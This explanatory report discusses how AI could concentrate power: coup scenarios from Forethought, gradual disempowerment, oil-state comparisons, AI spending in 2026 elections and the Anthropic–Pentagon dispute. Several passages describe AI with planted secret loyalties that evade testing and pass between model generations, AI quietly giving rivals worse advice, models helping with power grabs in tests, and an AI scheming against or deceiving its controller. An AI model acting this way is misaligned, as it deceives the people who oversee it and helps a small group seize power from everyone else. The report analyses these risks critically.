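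The number of AI workers a group controls matters as much as their skill. Forethought estimates that a developer could run between one and ten billion of them by 2030 if each needed no more computation than a human brain. Each would work around the clock, about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The estimate depends heavily on how efficiently the AI uses computation. But even if each copy needed a thousand times as much, the same hardware would do the work of 5 to 50 million people, which is still more than the number of soldiers in any army.

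Robots that could replace soldiers are further off. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. But even a cheap robot is of little use to a plotter unless it can do a soldier's job, and Forethought accepts that this will take significant technical progress. It wrote in April 2025 that every part of its argument depends on AI much more advanced than what existed then. Software has since come closer to what it describes, especially in hacking, but no army has robots that could replace its infantry.

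The authors think a coup is possible without a single leading developer, but much more likely with one. Their argument applies to both democracies and autocracies.

### Three ways to do without supporters

A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a tax official can leak an order to investigate the opposition. An AI workforce with singular loyalty, built openly to obey one leader, would do neither. Leaders could ask for such a workforce for ordinary reasons. A president wants officials to carry out his instructions, and he is often the formal head of the armed forces. In a war or another emergency, few people might insist on debating the details.

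It is also hard to write rules that would stop a robot army from obeying an illegal order. When a president and a supreme court disagree about what the law requires, human officers decide for themselves what to do. The designers of a robot army have to decide in advance, and if they leave the question open, the robots will still either obey or refuse in a crisis. Davidson told AXRP that an army loyal only to the president would violate the clear intention of the US Constitution, but that he couldn't be confident its text forbids one.

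An AI with a secret loyalty would, like a spy, appear to serve one party while working for another. Forethought thinks the head of an AI company is best placed to create one. That person could order the AI systems that do the company's research to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to its successors and eventually to systems that the armed forces buy. Researchers have built models that conceal a goal until a particular situation arises, and have sometimes found goals that colleagues planted. But nobody knows whether detection would work against a capable developer determined to defeat it.

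Besides using AI to replace supporters, a small group could weaken its opponents by keeping the best models to itself. Many employees of an AI company now need its best models for their work. If AI did the research, hardly anyone would need access, and the company could justify restricting it by citing the models' danger. Anthropic's staff and partners could still use Claude Mythos Preview, but Forethought fears a later stage at which only a few executives or officials can use the best models. They might also hide what those models can do, because when Forethought wrote, no general rule required developers to disclose the abilities of models they use internally.

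Each of these conditions makes the others easier to bring about. AI that openly obeys a company's head can build secretly loyal AI for him. A president with sole access to an AI that excels at strategy can ask it how to get obedient robots into the army, and whether those robots would support him if he broke the law. A secretly loyal AI can create exclusive access by using its full ability for its master and giving everyone else slightly worse advice, so that his opponents don't realise they are at a disadvantage.

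### From loyal AI to control of a state

Forethought describes several routes to power. They differ a great deal in how much they depend on technology that nobody has built:

| Route | What it needs | What already exists |
|---|---|---|
| A leader orders automated forces to seize power | Robot forces that put his orders above the law | Military AI that follows its operators' instructions, but no robot forces able to replace soldiers |
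| A developer takes over forces that are secretly loyal to it | A hidden loyalty that survives testing and passes between generations | Simple laboratory demonstrations |
| Someone hacks automated forces | A huge advantage in hacking, and weaknesses that many weapons share | AI that finds serious security flaws, but no army automated enough |
| Someone builds a private force in secret | AI that designs and makes weapons without human workers | AI that helps with design |
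| An elected leader removes the checks on his power | Obedient AI officials, or advice that his opponents can't match | Leaders who have done this without AI |

A plotter wouldn't need a fully automated army. Davidson thinks a plotter could succeed with 10% of the army if the other 90% did nothing during the crisis. In the example of the ten battalions, the revolt stopped at two because the third commander was waiting for three. If machines that obey the plotter made up any one of the remaining seven battalions, the third commander would see three in revolt and join them, and the rest would follow. One automated battalion in ten would be enough, even though most of the human commanders had no wish to start a coup. But this depends on those commanders being willing to follow, and if half of them would resist whatever the others did, the plotter would face a civil war.

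Another scenario in the report also uses Singh's theory but involves no robots. Most officers rely on the same AI adviser for strategy, and a few plotters take control of it and use it to tell everyone at once that the armed forces support the coup. Plotters in the twentieth century used captured radio stations for the same purpose. But Turkey's rebels failed because people had other sources of news, and officers who can telephone one another could discover that the message is false.

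An elected leader has less to hide. Governments often lack the staff to use all their legal powers. With cheap AI, a leader could enforce neglected laws against his opponents and watch far more people than human officers could. He could also replace the officials who might refuse to help him, including those who run elections. Davidson doesn't think this leader would need superhuman advice. Once the army's robots obey him, he can ignore a court. Davidson worries most about countries such as China and Russia, whose rulers have already removed many of the checks on their power.

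In a more ambitious version, the leader's AI designs campaigns so persuasive that his party wins by a landslide. Forethought admits that nobody knows how large an advantage AI will have over people in politics. Davidson recalls an experiment in which AI posing as a person on a Reddit forum was more persuasive than almost all human contributors. But changing a stranger's mind about one question is much easier than keeping the support of most voters for years while dismantling their courts. The opposition's campaigns will also improve if it can use similar AI.

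### Project Prometheus and where it could fail

Forethought's longest scenario combines all three conditions. In 2030 the US government merges frontier AI development into a single programme, Project Prometheus, and gives its fictional director, Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. He gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn the technology into weapons, and his AI adviser suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him. Each generation of AI passes this loyalty to the next, and no outside tester can find it. The armed forces then deploy drones, tanks and communications networks that secretly obey Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, robots surround the White House and Reeves declares himself head of state.

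The plan depends first on having no comparably strong rival developer. Congress could refuse to create the project, or divide authority over it. If a second developer survived, its AI could examine Reeves's systems and help build weapons that he didn't control. The risk of a coup therefore depends heavily on whether rivals can catch up.

His researchers could also stop him. They would see that the new systems obeyed one man, and they would be losing their jobs to those systems. As Davidson says, if an AI company asked its employees to keep quiet about a coup, the story would soon be in the news. Fewer people could expose the plan as employees left, so much depends on whether the secret work begins before or after they have gone. Even if Reeves waited until then, an investigator with a better test might find the hidden loyalty in an old copy of one of his models five years later.

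The AI itself might refuse to help, or it might have aims of its own. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, argues that anyone who succeeds in planting a secret loyalty in an AI should be frightened, because an AI that can deceive everyone else for him may be deceiving him too. Someone who was 95% sure the AI would obey him would be taking a one-in-twenty risk of handing it the country. The heads of AI companies already live very comfortably, which gives them less reason to take that risk.

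Davidson isn't convinced, because a developer could keep some tests private, never train the AI to pass them, and trust the results. He also expects secret loyalties to become possible before AI can scheme successfully by itself, because a plotter's AI workforce could spend months preparing a model for its tests, while a scheming model would have to work out how to pass them on its own. But he accepts that a plotter would need to get his AI into the armed forces faster than rival suppliers, and that anyone seriously worried about the AI's aims would be reluctant to hurry.

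The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gives this worry some support. But overconfident people attempt coups too, and an AI with its own aims might keep a human dictator as a figurehead for as long as foreign governments preferred to deal with a human.

The armed forces would be harder to fool than the scenario suggests. Davidson himself expects them to use hundreds of AI systems to control hundreds of kinds of equipment, rather than one model in thousands of identical robots. Someone would have to build a hidden loyalty into all these systems without being caught by the contractors reviewing the plans or the security officers looking for foreign sabotage. He thinks this might be impossible. Forethought replies that a country at war may cut testing short, and that the developer with the best AI may be the only organisation able to check its own work. Nobody can settle this yet because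 the systems and the tests don't exist.

Gradual deployment would also help, since an army that introduced robots over ten years would keep human units for most of that time. But neither testing nor delay offers much protection against robots that are openly loyal to a leader, since a robot meant to obey the president would pass a test of whether it does.

Reeves avoids the major difficulty of building a force by taking over weapons that the government has paid for. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds its own force. It uses AI to earn trillions of dollars and fills its factories with general-purpose robots, which start making military drones when the government tries to break the company up. A private army usually takes years to build and is impossible to hide, but factories that make ordinary goods would attract less suspicion. They would still need electricity, and a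 government that felt threatened could cut it off. In another version of this plan, a leader quickly builds overwhelming weapons in a few automated factories. Davidson says this version relies on the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligent AI.

The scenario ends when Reeves declares himself head of state, but the struggle over a coup usually begins with such a declaration. Fifty state governors, the remaining human troops and millions of workers would still have to decide whether to obey him. Their refusal might not matter if his machines could also police the country and run its economy. That would take far more automation than surrounding a building, and the scenario doesn't show that he has it.

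### Would today's models help?

Some developers have told their models to refuse to help with a power grab. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the values the company wants its model to have. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes the constitution's rule that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". OpenAI's policies forbid eroding people's participation in civic life, according to Martorell and colleagues.

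The word "illegitimately" leaves much to the model's judgment. The case is easy when a general asks for help arresting the cabinet, but harder when a president has a plausible legal argument for ignoring a court, which is how executive coups tend to proceed. It is also unclear who can enforce such a rule. Lawfare objects to the name "constitution" because a real constitution limits the ruler to protect the ruled, and Anthropic's document isn't meant to do that.

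Tests suggest that models follow such rules unreliably. In the PowerBench tests, models refused fewer than half of the requests to take power from a whole society. A real plot might look either worse or more innocent than a single test question, so these results are weak evidence of how models would respond to one. Forethought points out that much of the work would resemble lobbying, legal research or security testing, and that a pattern might become visible only across many conversations. A model could therefore refuse every obvious request and still help with a coup by doing a series of tasks that each look harmless.

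Models' political leanings are also easy to change. *AuAu* (2026) tested models from the United States, the European Union, Russia and China for authoritarian tendencies, such as submission to authority and aggression on its behalf. It found substantial tendencies in all of them, and a model's country of origin did not predict how strong they were. The tendencies became much stronger when the researchers added a simple authoritarian system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model before users arrive). Only two of the 17 models were robust to the prompt.

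The language of a question can also affect a model's answer. Martorell and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Piedrahita and others in which eight models' answers favoured democratic values and leaders, but became more favourable to authoritarian figures when the questions were in Mandarin, even for models from American developers.

Expressing an authoritarian opinion is very different from carrying out an illegal order, so these results don't establish that the same models would help with a coup. They are more relevant to singular loyalty. A government that wanted its AI officials to defer to one leader might partly achieve this with a few sentences of instructions, without retraining the model or hiding anything from its developer.

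The people who control a model's training have even more options. Forethought notes that some employees of AI companies already use versions that have few safeguards and help with almost anything, because they need them for certain kinds of research. A company could stop making these versions, or create them only for particular tests and delete them afterwards. As long as they exist, a public model's refusals won't restrain an executive who can use one of them without anyone else's permission.

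## Could power concentrate without anyone seizing it?

Most people could also lose power without a coup, if those in charge gradually stopped needing them. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has to keep them reasonably content. If AI did the work and AI companies paid the taxes, the government could neglect its citizens with little harm to itself, even if every official obeyed the law.

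### Why governments have needed ordinary people

Dean Ball, who runs an OpenAI team that studies how free societies should adapt to AI, argued in a September 2026 essay, written in a personal capacity, that AI could concentrate power without anyone seizing it. In his account, political power rests on force, and force has always required soldiers, police and a large bureaucracy, all funded by taxes on people's wages and production. Rulers therefore needed many people to cooperate, and those people could bargain for something in return. Autonomous weapons, automated offices and taxes on data centres could end that need. Ball warns that people could keep voting while losing any real say.

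Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxing people's work. A general strike cuts off that revenue for as long as it lasts, so the government will probably negotiate. If AI companies later provide 80% of the revenue, and their machines keep running during the strike, the government loses only 20%. The strikers may be just as angry and united, but they have much less bargaining power.

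*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments' need for workers, soldiers and police may protect people more than elections do, although few notice this because no government has ever been without that need. States built schools partly because they needed educated workers, and extended political rights partly because they needed motivated soldiers. A government that mistreats the families its soldiers and police come from also risks a mutiny.

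This protection can disappear without anyone intending it. A tax office run by AI may be cheaper and less corrupt than one run by people, and a country that keeps human soldiers may fear a neighbour that has replaced its own with AI. Each replacement can make sense on its own, and some would improve people's lives.

Past advances in military technology changed who mattered to rulers. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) describe how scarce bronze allowed a small elite of charioteers to dominate ancient battlefields. Iron later made it possible to arm whole armies, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. Drago and Laine expect AI to push toward concentrating them again, because a ruler could fight and earn money without most of the population.

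### Who would be in control?

Ball fears that one actor or a few could come to dominate everyone else. He mainly means governments and companies, but he also takes seriously the danger of AI escaping human control.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine expect there to be several "powerful actors", such as states and large corporations. They suggest that humans will probably control these actors "at least for a while". Drago and Laine doubt that one actor will defeat all the others, because they expect AI to improve gradually and robots to take time to build. On their account, most people would at best depend on the charity of these organisations.

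Kulveit and colleagues think that humans might not be in control at all. A company whose directors check every decision may lose to one that lets AI decide. Ministers may come to rely on AI to draft laws, and then to explain them. The people at the top would keep their titles but have little more influence than anyone else.

Only the accounts in which humans keep control support the claim that AI development will end with a small group in charge.

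### Is income from AI like income from oil?

Some governments already get most of their revenue from sources that require little work from their citizens. Political scientists call these rentier states. Saudi Arabia, for example, gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. The "resource curse" is the claim that such natural wealth harms the countries that have it. Both *Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Intelligence Curse* use rentier states as a warning about AI.

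There is good evidence that oil helps autocrats. Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and reported that no country with high oil and gas income had successfully become democratic since 1960. A statistical analysis that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil harms democracy. But the most reliable finding is that oil keeps existing autocracies in power. Its effect on existing democracies is much less clear. Some studies find that it makes them more stable, others find no such benefit, and a few find that it helps bring down democracies in poorer countries.

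The comparison with AI depends on why oil has this effect. According to the usual explanation, rulers who have oil money can lower taxes and spend generously, so fewer people demand a say in government. Ross finds some support for this in comparisons between countries, but calls the correlations somewhat fragile. He also describes an experiment in the Indonesian district of Blora, in which a "taxation" treatment led people to monitor public officials more closely but a "windfall" treatment did not. Other explanations depend less on taxes. For instance, oil money can pay for repression, and it makes office more valuable to whoever holds it.

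Haber and Menaldo (2007), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, reject the resource curse. They object that most studies compare oil states with other countries instead of testing whether a country changes after it finds oil. Many oil-rich autocracies might have been autocracies without oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore collected records, going back to the nineteenth century for some countries, and looked for changes as oil income grew. They also compared each producer with a similar country that had little oil, such as Venezuela with Colombia. They found no effect on democracy in either direction.

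Haber and Menaldo's method has the drawback of excluding Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, which were already major oil producers when they became independent. Ross and a colleague also replied to a later version of the study. They argued that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over the oil companies and started to keep most of the profits. When Ross and his colleague allowed for this change in Haber and Menaldo's data, the result reversed.

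If Ross is right about the 1970s, it matters a lot who owns AI. Private companies own today's leading AI systems, and governments take only a share of the profits in tax. That resembles the oil industry before governments took it over, when foreign companies kept most of the money and oil had only a weak effect on democracy. A government that owned its country's AI developers would be more like the oil states after those takeovers.

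Oil states also differ widely in how well they treat their people. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In a passage quoted in *The Intelligence Curse*, the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog report that Oman built public services, and the number of children who died for every thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, that number fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers such as Oman's spent money on their people because they feared a revolt. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that a state with AI could detect most threats early and defeat an uprising with drones, so its rulers might no longer have this reason to spend money on their people.

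Norway is the most encouraging exception. It gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per inhabitant in a public fund. But it had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. So its example is more reassuring for countries that already have good institutions when AI income arrives than for countries that would have to build them afterwards.

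Like oil income, AI income takes a lot of capital and few workers to produce. AI could be worse in some ways, because it doesn't run out, which gives a government less reason to develop other industries, and because it might replace the soldiers and officials a ruler with oil still needs.

In other ways the comparison overstates the danger. An oil state can sell to foreigners even if its own people have little to spend, whereas AI companies sell largely to businesses whose customers are ordinary people. According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the American economy. If workers lost their wages, many of the AI industry's customers would lose their sales. Drago and Laine answer that production could shift towards whatever the owners of AI want, such as security, luxury or colonies on Mars. That is possible, but it would require completely reorganising the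 economy, and the companies that sell to ordinary people would have strong reasons to resist.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of government revenue across the rich countries of the OECD. If that share rose to the share that oil states get from oil, they would take it as a sign that the curse had begun. This would be a useful warning, but their list of oil states includes Norway, a democracy, so a high share alone doesn't show that people have lost their say.

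### How wealth becomes political influence

Companies can gain political power even while governments still depend on voters. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), the economist Luigi Zingales described a loop that he named after the Medici, the banking family that came to rule Florence. A company with market power uses its profits to gain political influence, then uses that influence to get rules that protect its market power, which brings in more profit.

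The loop works best for a dominant company. Suppose a change in the law would be worth $10 billion a year to an industry. A company with 5% of the market would gain $500 million, and rivals that had spent nothing on lobbying would get the rest. A company with 60% would gain $6 billion, so it can justify spending far more on lobbying. An independent press, honest courts, strict limits on campaign money and rivals that want different rules can all interrupt the loop.

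The November 2026 US elections were a large test of what AI money can buy. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that the best-known network, Leading the Future, wants a single national set of AI rules instead of separate state laws. Its opponent, Public First, supports candidates who favour stricter regulation. Meta launched its own super PAC, partly to fight state regulation.

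Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Leading the Future raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The main organisation of Public First, which is on the opposing side, raised $80 million. Half of that came from the company Anthropic, whose closest competitor is OpenAI.

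The results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, written when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on the Alex Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

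Leading the Future's success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates held safe seats and would have won without help. Alex Bores's race is more informative. Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June even though his supporters in the AI industry outspent his opponents in the industry. Many other things affect a primary, so his defeat doesn't prove that $8 million ended his career. But other legislators may have concluded that regulating AI could end their careers.

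The victory also caused a backlash. Employees at OpenAI objected so strongly that Brockman abandoned a planned second donation of $25 million, and Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor later distanced himself from it. The two AI networks then largely withdrew from the general election. Only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

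Candidates backed by the industry's allies often lost in November. Committees linked to Leading the Future put more than $4 million into the campaign of Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

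Even the candidates who won didn't always do what their backers wanted. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation.

These results count against a simple version of Zingales's loop, in which the richest company gets the laws it wants. Voters had noticed AI and disliked it, and AI companies disagreed about regulation. The loop may work better on technical questions that few voters follow. Stopping a law also takes much less influence than passing one. A bill has to get through both houses of Congress and avoid a veto, as NDTV Profit points out, and a Leading the Future spokesman noted that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. An industry content with the existing rules could lose most of the elections it tries to influence and still keep those rules.

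Competition between donors has limits too. Anthropic and Leading the Future's backers disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but they all want to keep building it. A candidate who wanted to close the frontier labs could expect little money from either side.

### Control over what people read and believe

People can keep their votes and still lose power if somebody else shapes what they believe. Newspapers and television stations have long had some of this influence. An AI assistant could have more, because it answers each person's questions privately and can respond to their doubts.

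The evidence that AI can change political opinions is fairly strong. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Training models to persuade raised their persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changing their instructions raised it by as much as 27%. Using larger models or tailoring messages to the individual made less difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

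Persuasive chatbots don't obviously favour a few large companies. If training and instructions matter more than size, a small group with an open-weight model could also build one. We also can't infer much about elections from the experiment, because its participants had agreed to discuss politics, whereas most voters would ignore a stranger's chatbot.

Voters are less likely to ignore an assistant that they already use for work and shopping. Suppose that 40% of voters ask the same assistant about an election, and that it persuades one in fifty of them to switch from one candidate to the other. That is 0.8% of all voters, but it moves the gap between the candidates by 1.6 percentage points, which can decide a close race. Researchers could look for bias by asking the assistant the same questions about both candidates. The bias would be harder to detect if the assistant treated users differently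 or left out certain facts.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower change that requires no manipulator. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers' communities tended to die out with them. If AI systems write, recommend and summarise most of what people read, harmful ideas could keep spreading even as they damaged the people who believed them. AI could also produce and test new versions of an ideology faster than people learn to resist them. This part of the argument is more speculative than the part about taxes and soldiers, and it is hard to say what observation would refute it.

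### Could people keep power without economic leverage?

Voters would still have their legal rights after losing their jobs. The 2026 elections suggest that voters can use those rights against the AI industry when they are worried enough; 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Ball replies that written rights still have to be enforced. A government obeys an election result partly because soldiers, officials and taxpayers might stop cooperating if it didn't, and automation could remove that threat. But governments won't automate everything at once. Voters who saw their leverage shrinking could use what remained to demand protection, so a slow change gives them a better chance than a sudden one.

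Pensioners are a harder case for the theory. They no longer work or serve in the army, yet in many democracies they have great political influence because they vote in large numbers. However, they live among workers who expect to retire one day and would object if the government stopped paying pensions. They also rely on younger people to count the votes and enforce the results. Their example gives good reason to think that a minority without economic leverage can be safe in a working democracy, but much less reason to think that democracy would survive if nearly everyone were in their position.

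Governments could also tax AI companies and share out the money. Norway's fund shows that a democracy can do this with oil. Kulveit and colleagues accept that redistribution could keep people comfortable, but argue that it would make them more dependent on the state while the state came to depend on them less. Drago and Laine add that a country with generous payments might fall behind one that spent the same money on more AI. These are reasons to worry about how long redistribution would last, but they don't show that it would fail. Rich countries already spend a great deal on people who will never repay it, despite competing with countries that spend less.

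The argument is weaker if automation stays partial. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose power. Mass unemployment might interrupt that progress by bankrupting the AI companies' customers or bringing hostile politicians to office. People would also keep some leverage if AI could do only 90% of the work, but that leverage would be uneven. If only electricians and nurses were still essential, they could win high wages by striking, but an unemployed accountant would depend on them to strike on his behalf too.

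So far, workers' economic position has changed only modestly. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of American national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century. A narrower official measure, covering non-farm businesses, has declined since about 2000, long before today's AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records to show that since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to those in less exposed jobs. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. This could be the start of a wider change, or it could mean that AI replaces beginners and makes experienced staff more valuable.

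Wages may give little warning if the change does come. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In it, wages rise during the first part of automation because people become more productive at the tasks that remain, then collapse before AI has taken over all of them.

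## Would governments stop an AI company or join it?

An AI company that tried to take over a country would have to get past a government with an army, a police force and the power to make laws. A government that saw the attempt coming would probably stop it. But a head of government could use the same powers to take the company's AI for himself, or offer its managers a share of power in exchange for their help.

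### What each side can do to the other

| Who | Means of pressure | What it can achieve | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Courts and police | Fine the company, search its offices or arrest its managers | Needs evidence that someone broke a law |
| State | Procurement | Stop buying, and make its contractors stop too | Hurts less if the company has many private customers |
| State | Export controls | Block sales of chips or models abroad | Doesn't restrain the company at home |
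| State | Emergency powers | Force the company to supply the government | Courts can strike down an order that no law supports |
| State | Nationalisation | Take over the whole company | Usually needs a new law, and staff may leave |
| Company | Exclusive systems | Withhold AI that nobody else can offer | Rivals may soon catch up |
| Company | Skilled staff | Refuse to build or improve what the state wants | Staff may disagree with their managers |
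| Company | Services the state depends on | Threaten to withdraw them | The state can switch supplier or seize the equipment |

A company's threats work best when the government can't replace it quickly. Suppose a tax office runs on one company's AI and needs nine months to switch to another, while the government has enough cash to last three months without collecting taxes. If the company withdrew its AI, the government would be out of money for six months. But the company couldn't carry out this threat if the AI ran on the tax office's own computers and the company had no way to switch it off.

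Seizing a company can also be difficult. In 1952 the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. If an AI company's researchers resigned after a lawful takeover, the government might gain little more than the company's current models. The possibility of resignations would no longer protect the company if AI did its research.

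### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government used or threatened several of these measures against Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance while these terms applied. In July 2025 it also gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

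That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

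Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

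The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the department and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help in the meantime. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally found that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had written the memo justifying that finding, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

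Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, and that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from all dealings with the company. By then the government no longer disputed that Anthropic couldn't alter Claude or shut it down once the department had installed it.

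Anthropic lost in Washington, where the federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges thought a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than the danger of interfering with military supplies during a conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

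Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers interference by "any person". The Washington majority therefore didn't need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought Hegseth could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation, partly because it had once refused to answer researchers at another agency. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the Washington law also required malice.

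The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that the government was retaliating against Anthropic's public statements, while the Washington majority found that it was responding to the refused contract term.

In early December 2026, Lin's order still blocked the broader ban, but the department could exclude Anthropic from its contracts. Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

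### Who prevailed?

The department did not get Claude without restrictions, and Anthropic lost a customer without stopping the armed forces from using other companies' AI. Hegseth had told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Competition between developers therefore made Anthropic's refusal less effective. If Anthropic had been the only frontier developer, its refusal would have mattered more, but the government would also have had a stronger reason to force it to comply.

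The lost contract was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of October. The ban on dealing with contractors was far more dangerous. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with their worries, and it estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. Its record flotation in November shows that the dispute did not cripple it. But Lin had suspended the ban after 27 days, and a government that courts did not restrain might have done much more damage.

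A government that is partly restrained still has a lot of power. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create risks for everyone involved. A contractor that uses Claude may switch to another model rather than study the two rulings.

The government also found Anthropic hard to give up. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

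Supporters of both sides treat the case as a warning about concentrated power. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions that belong to elected leaders, and few people would want a company's directors to decide which wars their country can fight. Writing for the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier of vital AI creates by reserving control over lawful military uses.

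Anthropic's supporters are more worried about the government. In its request for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* also says the government may now be able to use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. The worry is more serious because the uses Anthropic refused to allow, mass surveillance and weapons that need no soldiers, are what an aspiring dictator would want.

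Hegseth's charge was exaggerated, because Anthropic's restrictions were promises in a contract and the company could neither see nor stop the department's use of Claude. The department later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version, which is the danger of secret loyalty. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. But people who worry about secret loyalties in every company's models will find little reassurance in that.

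The evidence for the charge against the government is stronger, at least on the record Lin reviewed. Officials announced the punishment before completing the procedure meant to justify it. Lin objected that officials had tried to stop others from dealing with Anthropic because it had criticised the government. But refusing to buy a product isn't a power grab, and she accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked.

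### An accord, an inquiry and growing dependence

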